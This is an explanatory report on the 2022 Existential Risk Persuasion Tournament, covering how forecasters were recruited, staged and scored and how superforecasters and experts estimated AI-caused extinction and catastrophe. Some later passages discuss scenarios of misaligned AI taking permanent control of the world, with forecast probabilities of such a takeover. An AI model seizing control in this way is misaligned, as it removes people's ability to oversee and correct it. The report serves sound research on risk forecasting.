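# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: its design and its estimates of AI risk

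## What the tournament was and why it was run

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, was a forecasting exercise about threats to human survival, held from June to October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran it, and soon afterwards launched the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In the tournament, 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts put probabilities on disasters from artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources, argued about them in writing, and forecast again. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

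The two groups' forecasts differed most in percentage points on AI and were closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

### Reading the two figures

A 3% chance of human extinction by 2100 is a degree of belief. It expresses how strongly a person expects the event, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). Nobody can measure it as a frequency, because there is no long run of similar centuries in which to count extinctions. But comparing many forecasts with known outcomes can show whether a person's degrees of belief are accurate. If someone gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen, and if forty do, the person's beliefs were badly off. Checking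 beliefs near 0.38% takes far more forecasts, since only about one such event in 263 should happen.

The median is the middle forecast when a group's forecasts are listed in order. If five people give 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is about 4.7%. The median is useful when opinions vary so widely, because one very high forecast can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. For the same reason, the median doesn't show how widely the forecasts vary. It would still be 0.4% if the fifth person had answered 90%.

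Small probabilities are often easier to compare as odds. The experts' figure of 3% is about 1 in 33, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 263. The gap is only 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure is nearly eight times the superforecasters', a difference of a little less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

The format of the question may also affect the answer. In a separate FRI survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, almost six orders of magnitude lower, when it asked for odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. In a comment on the announcement of the tournament's results, a reader asked whether a similar effect could explain the experts' high estimates of AI risk. An FRI employee, writing in a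 personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, because most experts arrived with settled views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. The employee also conceded that the designers had not spent much time on this effect, and nobody in the exchange could say how much weaker it was.

### Where superforecasters come from

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, launched a contest to find better ways of forecasting world events, as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. Two of the questions, given in the essay *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, were whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year and whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. According to Popular Science's *How a US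 intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, participants answered with probabilities, such as 75% for yes and 25% for no. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, both at the University of Pennsylvania, led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which collected more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions over four years. IARPA's target was to beat the state of the art by more than 50%, and the project beat it by more than 70%.

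Some of the project's volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest and became the superforecasters. IARPA (2017) reported that the average forecast of the historically most accurate forecasters was better than the forecasts of individuals. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy, according to a summary of the research on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

The superforecasters earned their record over "a year or two", the economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Most of their questions were about elections, protests, prices and the like. Karger added that most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A forecast of AI extinction by 2100 falls outside that record because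 it looks much further ahead, concerns a different kind of event and involves a much lower probability. Tetlock himself had doubted that forecasts far beyond the short range would be useful. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% deserves attention because of their record, but in 2022 nobody had shown that their skill extends to such a question.

### The numbers that existed before

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run a large tournament on existential risk. COVID-19 had made pandemic risk vivid, and some people were claiming to have predicted the pandemic. The best-known estimates of threats to humanity came from *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the risk of existential catastrophe (a wider category than extinction) over the coming century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear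 war. Many people cited these estimates, but they were one man's judgement across several fields.

Other estimates came from blogs, opinion pieces, think-tank reports and a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly. These estimates also measured different things. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that existing definitions of AI risk ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone, so two forecasters could seem to disagree when they had only answered different questions. The organisers wanted many people to forecast using one set of definitions, and they wanted specialists in each danger to forecast the other dangers too. Karger compares existential risk with inflation, for which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for their expectations since the 1960s. People who disagree about policy can therefore at least start from a common record of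 what forecasters expected. Existential risk had no such record, though people at congressional hearings and policy workshops already assumed that the risks were large enough to matter.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Participants learn where they went wrong, and after enough questions everyone can see who forecasts well. Forecasts made in 2022 about human extinction by 2100 can't be scored this way, because survival couldn't be confirmed for 78 years and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

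*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored strictly but may have little to do with extinction, while the questions policy-makers care about most may take decades to resolve. The paper proposes using both kinds and adding a test called reciprocal scoring for the distant ones. Forecasters would predict what will happen and also what other skilled forecasters will say, and the second prediction can be scored within days.

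Karger and colleagues acknowledged that scoring forecasters on how well they predict their peers' forecasts is a "silver standard", second to scoring them against real outcomes, and that agreement between teams can reflect a shared mistake. Their case for the method rests partly on a 2005 study by Tetlock, which found that accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", people who reason from one big theory, when they forecast about five years ahead in their own speciality. Tetlock's explanation was that slow feedback lets people indulge their theories. If he is right, forecasters who will learn next week how well they predicted their peers' forecasts should be more careful than those who won't get their results until 2042. Karger and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis to test.

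For the short-range half of the plan somebody has to find early signs that really bear on the distant outcome, and an expert's hunch is a weak guide. The paper's device is the conditional tree, a chain of questions in which each answer should shift the forecasts that come after it. One example begins by asking whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030. If yes, the chance of global economic growth above 15% in a year by 2045 is 45%; if no, it is 10%. The authors grade a question A by its Evidence Ratio for a later event X:

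Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average spread of forecasts within the two branches)

Here p is a probability, the spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and ε is a term added to the spread. With a spread of 10 percentage points in each branch, and ignoring ε, the software question would score 35 ÷ 10, or 3.5. An example in the paper of a useless question is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series. Expected growth is the same whether or not they win, so the numerator and the ratio are both zero. However, the ratio measures forecasters' beliefs about the links between events, and those beliefs can also be wrong. FRI listed trees for AI risk among its planned projects after the XPT.

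The tournament's planners modelled how the usefulness of forecasts changes with how far ahead they look. They assumed that accuracy shrinks by a factor d raised to the square root of the number of years, and that usefulness is accuracy multiplied by how much time a warning leaves for action. With d at 0.75, their figure for forecasters who must wait for real outcomes, usefulness peaked 5 to 10 years out. With d at 0.9, the value they hoped reciprocal scoring would achieve, it peaked at 20 to 40 years. They said these figures were guesses. Under the same formula, a 2022 forecast about 2100 keeps about 8% of its short-range accuracy in the pessimistic case and 39% in the hopeful one. The tournament's most quoted estimates are for 2100, where the planners' model implies little accuracy from forecasters who get no early feedback and only moderate accuracy from those who do.

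### Why the organisers added persuasion

Karger and colleagues remark that a forecast of "42%" without an explanation frustrates readers. US intelligence agencies' response to the IARPA work supports this. They had seen crowd forecasts perform well but still did not build them into their reporting. Karger attributed this partly to bureaucracy and weak incentives, and partly to decision-makers wanting the reasoning behind a figure before acting on it. The early tournaments had measured accuracy but not the quality of explanations.

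So the 2022 paper proposed a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", the name under which Tetlock's team then advertised the XPT. Teams would try to change each other's forecasts, and an explanation would earn credit only if it moved readers towards the truth. For one reader, the score is

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

where p is the reader's forecast before seeing the explanation, Δ is the change afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all readers gives the explanation's persuasiveness. Suppose an argument lifts a reader from 40% to 60%. If the event happens, the score is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If it does not, the score is −0.20, and the persuasive writer has done harm. The point of the rule was to reward "educators, not demagogues".

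Scoring a forecast requires knowing the outcome. The organisers can therefore check whether a persuasive argument about next year was also a good one, but for extinction by 2100 they can see only whether the argument persuaded people.

The tournament's designers expected generalist superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists, and specialists to be better at picking out warning signs. They also thought specialists would be more prone to false alarms that fitted their theories. They gave even odds on whether mixed teams would beat teams of one kind. The XPT brought superforecasters and experts together partly to find out, and Forecasting Research Institute staff listed this exchange of knowledge and arguments among the tournament's purposes when they announced the results. Another purpose was to test whether persuasive explanations and skill at predicting other participants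 are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster. A longer-term aim was to collect forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 from the same people, so that researchers can eventually measure whether those who are accurate on the earlier dates are also accurate on the later ones.

### Dates, publication and money

Karger and colleagues first posted their plan in January 2022. Recruitment ran into May, forecasting began in June, and participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so all the tournament's forecasts predate it, and the participants have not revised them since. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced itself as a new organisation after the tournament ended. In its launch post, FRI described earlier forecasting research as a proof of concept that still needed work before it could guide real decisions.

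The results appeared in July 2023 as a working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Karger described it as 800 pages with 2,000 footnotes and advised most people to read the executive summary. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), takes up 18 pages of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In it, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues gave more space to why months of discussion changed so few people's minds. They suggested that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the danger of embarrassing feedback receded. Tetlock had proposed something similar about hedgehogs. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next large group is due in 2030.

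Members of Founders Pledge, an organisation of entrepreneurs who commit part of their proceeds to charity, funded the 2022 paper. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave no money specifically for the XPT. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that in December 2022, after the forecasts had closed, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's future research. In September 2023 it added a $75,000 prize for the XPT report, calling the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. This timing makes it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy paid for the answer it wanted. However, while the tournament was still recruiting, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had publicly recommended it and said he expected to fund later forecasting work on existential risk.

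## Choosing the forecasters and taking them through four stages

The XPT's main result compares two groups, so it depends on whom the organisers put in each. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that Tetlock's earlier research had already identified the superforecasters, which made them the easier group to define. There was no such list of experts, and Karger admitted that the organisers had no good definition of an expert. The organisers wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk, and asked professional contacts to forward the invitation.

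Phil Tetlock's research team also advertised openly. Its sign-up page, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, collected email addresses ahead of broader recruiting. The team then posted a call on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The team wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. Applicants answered questions about their views on existential risk, and the team encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway.

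More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, according to a working paper footnote that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. When they disagreed, a third rater decided after a group discussion. The organisers then offered places to the applicants they judged best qualified.

They also tried to match the number of specialists in each field to the number of questions about it. AI, for example, had more questions than climate change and so got more experts. About 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI and about ten in nuclear risk. The other 40 or so worked on biological risk, climate change or existential risk in general. This approach left some fields with very few experts. With ten nuclear experts, the median lies between the fifth and sixth forecasts, and recruiting two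 or three different people could have shifted it noticeably.

### Who counted as an AI expert

The analysts' decisions determined whose forecasts went into which median. A virologist who forecasts AI extinction is an expert in the tournament but not a domain expert on that question. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, reports in McCluskey (2023), *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts answered the question on AI extinction. The AI experts' median is therefore the 14th of 27 forecasts, ranked from lowest to highest. If the analysts had admitted four more applicants, all very worried about AI, the median would have moved up two places. How much that would change the published figure depends on how close together the middle forecasts were.

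Outsiders can check publications and work history, and having two independent raters limits the influence of one person's idea of expertise. But a publication about the dangers of AI doesn't show that its author knows how AI systems work. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He also doubted that the organisers could have done much better, because they had too little money and prestige to offer the best experts.

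The tournament counted both people who build AI systems and people who study catastrophic risks as AI experts, and its headline figure for that group doesn't separate them. It isn't obvious whose knowledge matters more for forecasting human extinction from AI. The builders may have a better sense of how fast AI will improve, while the risk researchers may have thought harder about whether anything could kill everyone.

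FRI's publications give different totals for the two groups. The usual figures are 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a page introducing FRI's posts on the findings, reverses them. The usual figures must be right, because superforecasters gave 88 answers on AI extinction, more than a group of 80 could have supplied. The dropout rates, discussed below, also fit only the usual figures.

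The several hundred members of the public in FRI's separate survey came from the online platform Prolific and did not go through the tournament's four stages.

### How the volunteers may differ from other experts

Karger called the experts a "convenience sample", meaning people who were available and willing rather than randomly drawn from a known population. The working paper includes a similar caveat. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the recruitment had been somewhat ad hoc, and that the experts were more closely linked to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than the people the word "expert" usually brings to mind.

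About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup (about 34 and eight people, if everyone answered). Many people in the movement regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and the organisers had advertised on its forum. Part of the gap between the two groups' AI forecasts may therefore be due to where the organisers recruited the experts.

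It is hard to say how large a part these links played. Attending a meetup might make someone more worried about AI, but someone who was already worried, perhaps after years of studying the subject, also has a reason to attend. Excluding everyone with links to the movement would have removed a possible source of bias, but also many of the people who work on existential risk full time. It would be more useful to compare the AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't, although with 27 people, both groups would be very small.

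Bias from effective altruism doesn't easily explain the nuclear forecasts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement expected effective altruists to give low estimates of nuclear extinction, because Ord had put the risk of nuclear existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. The nuclear experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, more than five times as high, although extinction is the narrower category. This is weak evidence from about ten people, but it suggests that these experts were not just repeating the movement's best-known numbers.

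Another reader suspected that the selection had more to do with personality. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but unusual for an academic or a policy analyst, and the few academics and analysts who agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader suggested giving all participants a standard personality test and recruiting a third group, such as university researchers in unrelated fields, whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. If those researchers also gave high estimates, that would suggest that willingness to join was part of the explanation. The argument is plausible, but the reader's only evidence was that the experts were hard to recruit and dropped out at a high rate, which a shortage of time would also explain.

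Karger would prefer to sample from a defined list of people. He cited surveys by the researcher Katja Grace and the research group AI Impacts, which start from a list of computer science authors. Many of those authors don't reply, so self-selection affects these surveys too, but readers know which population the researchers approached and can ask how the people who answered differ from the rest. The XPT didn't sample from a defined population. Its 3% estimate comes from 27 AI specialists who volunteered, so it can't show what AI specialists in general believed in 2022.

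### Stage one: forecasting alone

The tournament had 59 questions. FRI's later count of 172 probably treats the different dates and parts of a question as separate questions. Everyone had to forecast the main risks of catastrophe and extinction. The organisers also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, for example on AI progress. Participants could answer more, and a few answered every question. McCluskey recalls that the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at others.

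Random assignment stops people from choosing only the questions on which they already have strong opinions. It also spreads the specialists across the questions. Only two AI experts, along with 33 superforecasters and five experts from other fields, forecast the most computing power used in a single AI experiment, a question that was optional for most people. The median of two forecasts is almost no evidence of what AI experts think. Karger has since concluded that the tournament had too many questions, and that a smaller set, or a single topic for each person, would have produced better discussion.

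In the first stage, participants forecast privately, before seeing anyone else's numbers. In every stage, they gave a probability or other estimate and wrote a rationale explaining how they had reached it. Karger recalls that the tournament produced more than five million words, or about 30,000 per participant.

Private forecasts are valuable because people's mistakes are then more likely to differ. When some forecasts are too high and others too low, the median may be close to the truth. But if the forecasters have all read the same confident comment first, they may all be wrong in the same direction, which makes the median wrong too. The first stage also gives the baseline needed to measure whether the later debates changed anything.

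The first-stage forecasts were not fully independent, though. The experts had often read the same literature, and the question pages displayed "Prior Forecasts", estimates that other people had already published. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the working paper and the journal article, reports that evaluators for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked whether these estimates had shifted participants' answers towards them. They also criticised a lack of training. The original call had promised a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial.

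Making forecasts alone took people new to a field a long time. One participant, commenting on the announcement, cited a note that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Many people postponed or skipped the shorter-range questions, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had too little early data on those questions to compare the start of the tournament with the end, which he called a flaw. For most of these questions, the tournament therefore can't show whether debate made people more accurate.

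### Stage two: teams of one kind

The organisers next put participants into online teams, keeping superforecasters and experts separate. Team members read one another's forecasts and rationales, discussed them in writing and revised their own numbers. They could also forecast more questions. The expert teams mixed all the fields, so at this stage an AI specialist debated mostly with specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and other subjects.

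Keeping the superforecasters and experts apart at first let each group pool its knowledge and work out its own position before meeting the other, without having to defer to the experts' better credentials or the superforecasters' better forecasting records. It also gave the organisers a forecast from each group that the other had not yet influenced.

A drawback of working in teams is that people may become attached to their team's position. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. Someone who has spent weeks defending a low estimate among people who agree with it may be more reluctant to raise it later.

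According to the journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the XPT's design drew heavily on the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously over several rounds and a coordinator controls what they learn of one another's answers. Anonymity makes it easier to judge an argument without thinking about who made it, and to change one's mind without embarrassment. Unlike in Delphi, XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw one another's forecasts and rationales earlier than in many Delphi exercises. In the article, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conceded that not requiring anonymity throughout "may have been a mistake" and suggested anonymous judgements in all four stages next time.

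Many participants knew their teammates only by username. But a username still links a person's forecasts and comments from week to week, so teammates can see when someone has changed their mind. Hiding real names would therefore remove only part of the pressure to stay consistent, and a future tournament might need to hide changes of forecast as well.

### Stage three: merged teams

In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team (Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). The new teams debated the questions again, and members could then revise their individual forecasts without having to accept a team figure.

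A participant remembered a team of about a dozen usernames. If that was a merged team, 169 people would make about 14 merged teams, each with about two of the roughly 30 AI experts. If it was a team before merging, about 14 single-type teams would have merged into about seven, each with about four AI experts. These estimates ignore dropouts and assume that the organisers spread the experts evenly. With so few experts on a team, one persuasive or silent expert could make a large difference to what the team heard about AI.

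Merging let each side test its case on people who didn't share its assumptions. Experts could supply facts the superforecasters lacked, and superforecasters could point out where a vivid story had led an expert to give too high a probability. In a comment on McCluskey's post, one expert participant reported persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions.

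However, superforecasters made up 55% of those who answered the question on AI extinction and more than 80% of those who answered the one on computing power. McCluskey suspected that this majority put mild peer pressure on the domain experts. He also thought superforecasters were probably more persuasive, because they had more practice in turning general knowledge into probabilities. If so, an expert might move toward the superforecasters' view because it was better presented or more widely held, without having learned anything new about AI.

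The design also makes it hard to tell what mixing the teams achieved. The organisers could have kept some teams unmixed throughout the tournament for comparison, but by Clancy's account they merged every superforecaster team. The third stage can therefore be compared only with the second, and between those stages participants also had more time to think, more news to read, and fewer colleagues because some had dropped out.

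Participants debated in comment threads on a website. The organisers set no hours for live discussion and gave the teams no moderator to work out why two people disagreed. Karger had hoped that bringing people together would be enough, but now thinks that more structure would have helped. Written threads let people in different time zones take part and give researchers a complete record. But one participant, who would have preferred teams of three to five, waited more than a week for most replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Another wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were suitable for such complicated subjects.

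McCluskey recalls that the website spread new discussion over many pages, and that teammates often couldn't see a forecast because someone had entered the data in the wrong order. Some people therefore revised their forecasts without seeing everything they were meant to see.

### Stage four: reading other teams' work

Towards the end, each team wrote wikis, shared pages that set out its forecasts and arguments. In the fourth stage, participants read other teams' wikis and saw their forecasts. They had until the end of October to make final revisions to their own forecasts.

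This stage gives forecasters a last chance to find important arguments their own team overlooked, by reading other teams' wikis. They read those wikis without having taken part in the quarrels behind them. McCluskey found the exercise nearly useless, because other teams had rarely thought of anything important that his own had missed. The teams may have covered the main arguments well, or they may all have read the same few sources. The extra reading also came when people were tired and many had already left.

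McCluskey says the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months in total, which leaves roughly one to two months of the June-to-October schedule for everything else. He thought the discussion had mostly stopped producing anything new after a couple of weeks, partly because people had to spread their attention over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages. They may have disagreed because they were in different teams.

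### Who dropped out

*Deep Analysis* quotes the working paper's overall dropout rate of 34%, counted "from initial forecasts to completion of the tournament". It also quotes the journal article's statement that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. These figures match the separate dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started.

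| Group | Started | Completed all four stages | Dropout | Answered on AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% | 88 |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% | 71 |
| Total | 169 | 111 | 34% | 159 |

If the totals had been reversed, the dropout rates would have been 10% and 56%. The percentages leave out people who applied or accepted a place but never made an initial forecast, so they understate how hard it was to get experts to take part.

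The tournament was designed to balance superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters made up 53% of participants at the start, but by the end they were 65% of those still following the full programme, outnumbering experts by nearly two to one.

The effect of dropouts on the estimates depends on how researchers treat their forecasts. Suppose five experts begin at 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 6%, and the two most worried then leave. If the researchers drop those two forecasts, the median falls to 2% although nobody has changed their mind. If they keep them, the median stays at 6%, but those two forecasts can't reflect anything the experts would have heard later.

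FRI seems to have kept forecasters who did not complete all four stages in its main tables. It counts 71 experts on the question of AI extinction, 32 more than the number who completed every stage, so at least 32 of the 71 missed some part of the process. For many of the experts, the published figures therefore reflect what they thought when they stopped taking part, rather than their view after four months of debate.

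Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that dropout was a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed, since the tournament may have understated how much people would have moved if everyone had stayed. He was less worried about the final estimates, because those who stayed had not changed their minds much and he thought that those who left tended to be people who wouldn't have changed much anyway. His view of those who left is a guess, since they never made the later forecasts. It is a reasonable guess if they left because they were busy. If they left because the other side's arguments irritated them, the guess might still be right, but the debates would have lost some of the people whose disagreement was most needed.

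Participants' accounts mention workload more than anything else. One lost motivation because every task took longer than expected and other people's notes, often written hastily, were hard to read. Another found the tournament "a drag at points" but stayed because of a sense of commitment, belief in the project and the prospect of payment. FRI changed its approach as a result, and for a later study of nuclear risk it planned to survey 100 experts without asking them to debate online for four months.

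### Complaints about careless answers and doubtful superforecasters

After the results came out, several participants criticised the quality of the forecasters in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One, who believed that the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, said, "I'm really not." Only about a third of this person's group joined the discussion, and one member argued that human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another participant, who had seen similar things, concluded that the selection of superforecasters had not been very strict.

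These comments conflict with Karger's description of the superforecasters as people whom earlier research had identified. McCluskey writes that he "signed up as a superforecaster", but we can't tell from this what checks, if any, followed. A few misclassified people would have little effect on a median of 88 forecasts. If five of them had all given very high estimates, removing them would move the median down by only two or three places in the ranking. A large number would be more serious, because the case for trusting the 0.38% figure depends on the forecasting record of the people who produced it, and we can't tell from three or four comments how many were misclassified.

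Some of the answers were plainly careless. One participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Someone else, asked how many humans would live in the future, entered a number below 100. The participant hoped that FRI had filtered out such answers. Medians give some protection against absurd numbers, but less against plausible numbers entered without thought, which are much harder to spot.

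Karger had followed the discussions as an administrator and agreed that their quality varied. He thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He could not say what share was good, but he saw serious engagement in every group. He also objected that critics can say participants in any study should have thought harder, and argued that the XPT had got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. Clancy estimates that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. This is a fair defence of the XPT when compared with quick surveys, but it doesn't answer the complaint that some participants weren't trying.

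The Forecasting Research Institute later analyzed the short-range questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, so participants were not, on the whole, guessing at random. But the near-tie doesn't settle the complaint about the superforecasters, because it could mean either that the experts were also good forecasters or that the superforecaster group included people who didn't belong in it.

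## Writing questions about catastrophe and extinction

The organisers asked every participant two questions about AI risk, one on extinction and one on catastrophe, each for 2030, 2050 and 2100. For extinction, participants estimated the chance that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. For catastrophe, they estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

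Both thresholds are extreme. The world had about 8 billion people in 2022, so a catastrophe meant more than 800 million deaths. A war that killed everyone in the United States and Russia would fall well short of that. Extinction meant losing more than 99.9999% of humanity. A disaster that killed one person in nine and one that left 10,000 survivors would both be catastrophes but not extinctions, so the answers don't show how forecasters would have divided their probability between them. One reader of the results wanted to know whether an intermediate loss, perhaps 70% of the population, would be enough to make civilisation collapse permanently, which the two AI questions didn't address.

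The five-year limit also excludes slow disasters. If AI killed 1% of people every year for 30 years, about a quarter of them would die, but deaths would not reach 10% in any five-year period.

Superforecasters may even give higher estimates than experts when the threshold is much lower. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that a newer Forecasting Research Institute panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%. The panel answered nearly four years after the XPT, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a superforecaster can think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and also expect it to do serious harm.

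### When AI counts as the cause

Forecasters also had to decide what it means for AI to "cause" a disaster. The short wording doesn't define "cause", and FRI kept the full resolution details separate from it. The word could be read broadly, so that AI is the cause if the deaths wouldn't have happened without it, or narrowly, so that an AI system must itself have done the killing or at least started the events that led to the deaths.

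Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a virus, then makes and releases it without the model's help, and a billion people die. This is an AI catastrophe on the broad reading and a biological attack on the narrow one. Even the broad reading is hard to apply if the group could have designed the virus without AI, given another year.

The main tournament had no separate question about extinction from engineered pathogens. Hadshar explains that the funders worried about information hazards (discussing such risks could spread dangerous knowledge), so FRI put the pathogen questions in a one-off survey afterwards. According to the forum post *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, the question on extinction from non-human causes also excluded natural pathogens. During the tournament, a participant worried about AI-designed viruses could therefore include them only under AI or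 total risk.

A nuclear war started by an AI system fits the AI question on either reading, and it also fits the nuclear question, so adding the two estimates counts the same war twice. FRI avoided this problem by asking about total risk directly. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that AI progress could raise the risk from weapons and pathogens, and that this might be one reason people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

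If AI systems took permanent control of the world and killed nobody, neither question would count it.

FRI's 2026 panel kept the 10% threshold and asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Panel members still disagreed about which catastrophes to count as caused by AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the non-AI routes were substantial risks of their own. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give different estimates of AI risk. The XPT's participants may have differed in the same way in 2022, but their medians don't show how much.

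### Why extinction and not existential catastrophe

Karger described the XPT's two outcomes as two types of existential catastrophe, but neither matches the usual definition. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This would include a world dictatorship that could never be overthrown and might include a permanent loss of control to AI, but it would exclude a disaster that killed 10% of humanity if the survivors recovered. Ord's estimates also run to 2120, so his 10% for AI is not directly comparable to the XPT experts' 3%.

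The organisers may have dropped the broader concept, despite the word "existential" in the tournament's name, because deaths are easier to define. A reader suggested this reason, and someone who worked on FRI's write-up guessed the same, though they hadn't been there when the organisers set the questions. The reason is sensible, because people can count a population, at least in principle, but they would have to agree on what humanity could have achieved before they could decide whether it had lost its potential.

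However, the choice makes some people who worry about AI look like sceptics. A forecaster who expected AI to take over but leave most people alive should have given low probabilities on both questions. Several teams argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, which is a decent argument against extinction but has almost no bearing on whether AI could take control. Another reader wanted future tournaments to ask about dictatorship, lasting dystopia and loss of control, and thought the date of losing control might matter more than the date of any later disaster.

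A forecasting group called Samotsvety did ask about takeover. Its 13 forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. The XPT superforecasters gave about a 2% chance of AI catastrophe. The difference in wording probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the forecasters were also different people.

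The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried broader wording in a smaller project in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It asked two groups of 11 people, one sceptical and one concerned, for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Karger put the sceptics' estimate at 0.1% and the concerned group's at 25%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about timing. That seems right, but FRI changed the deadline and the list of outcomes together, and a longer list would raise the estimates even with the old deadline.

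### The other questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later counted 172 questions, about three for each of the original 59. This is consistent with FRI counting each date separately, since the AI extinction question would then count as three.

Participants forecast AI's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other questions covered the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the use of nuclear weapons, and how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths would occur by 2030. Economic questions included how many people in rich countries would be in the labour force. Participants also forecast the total number of humans who will live in the future.

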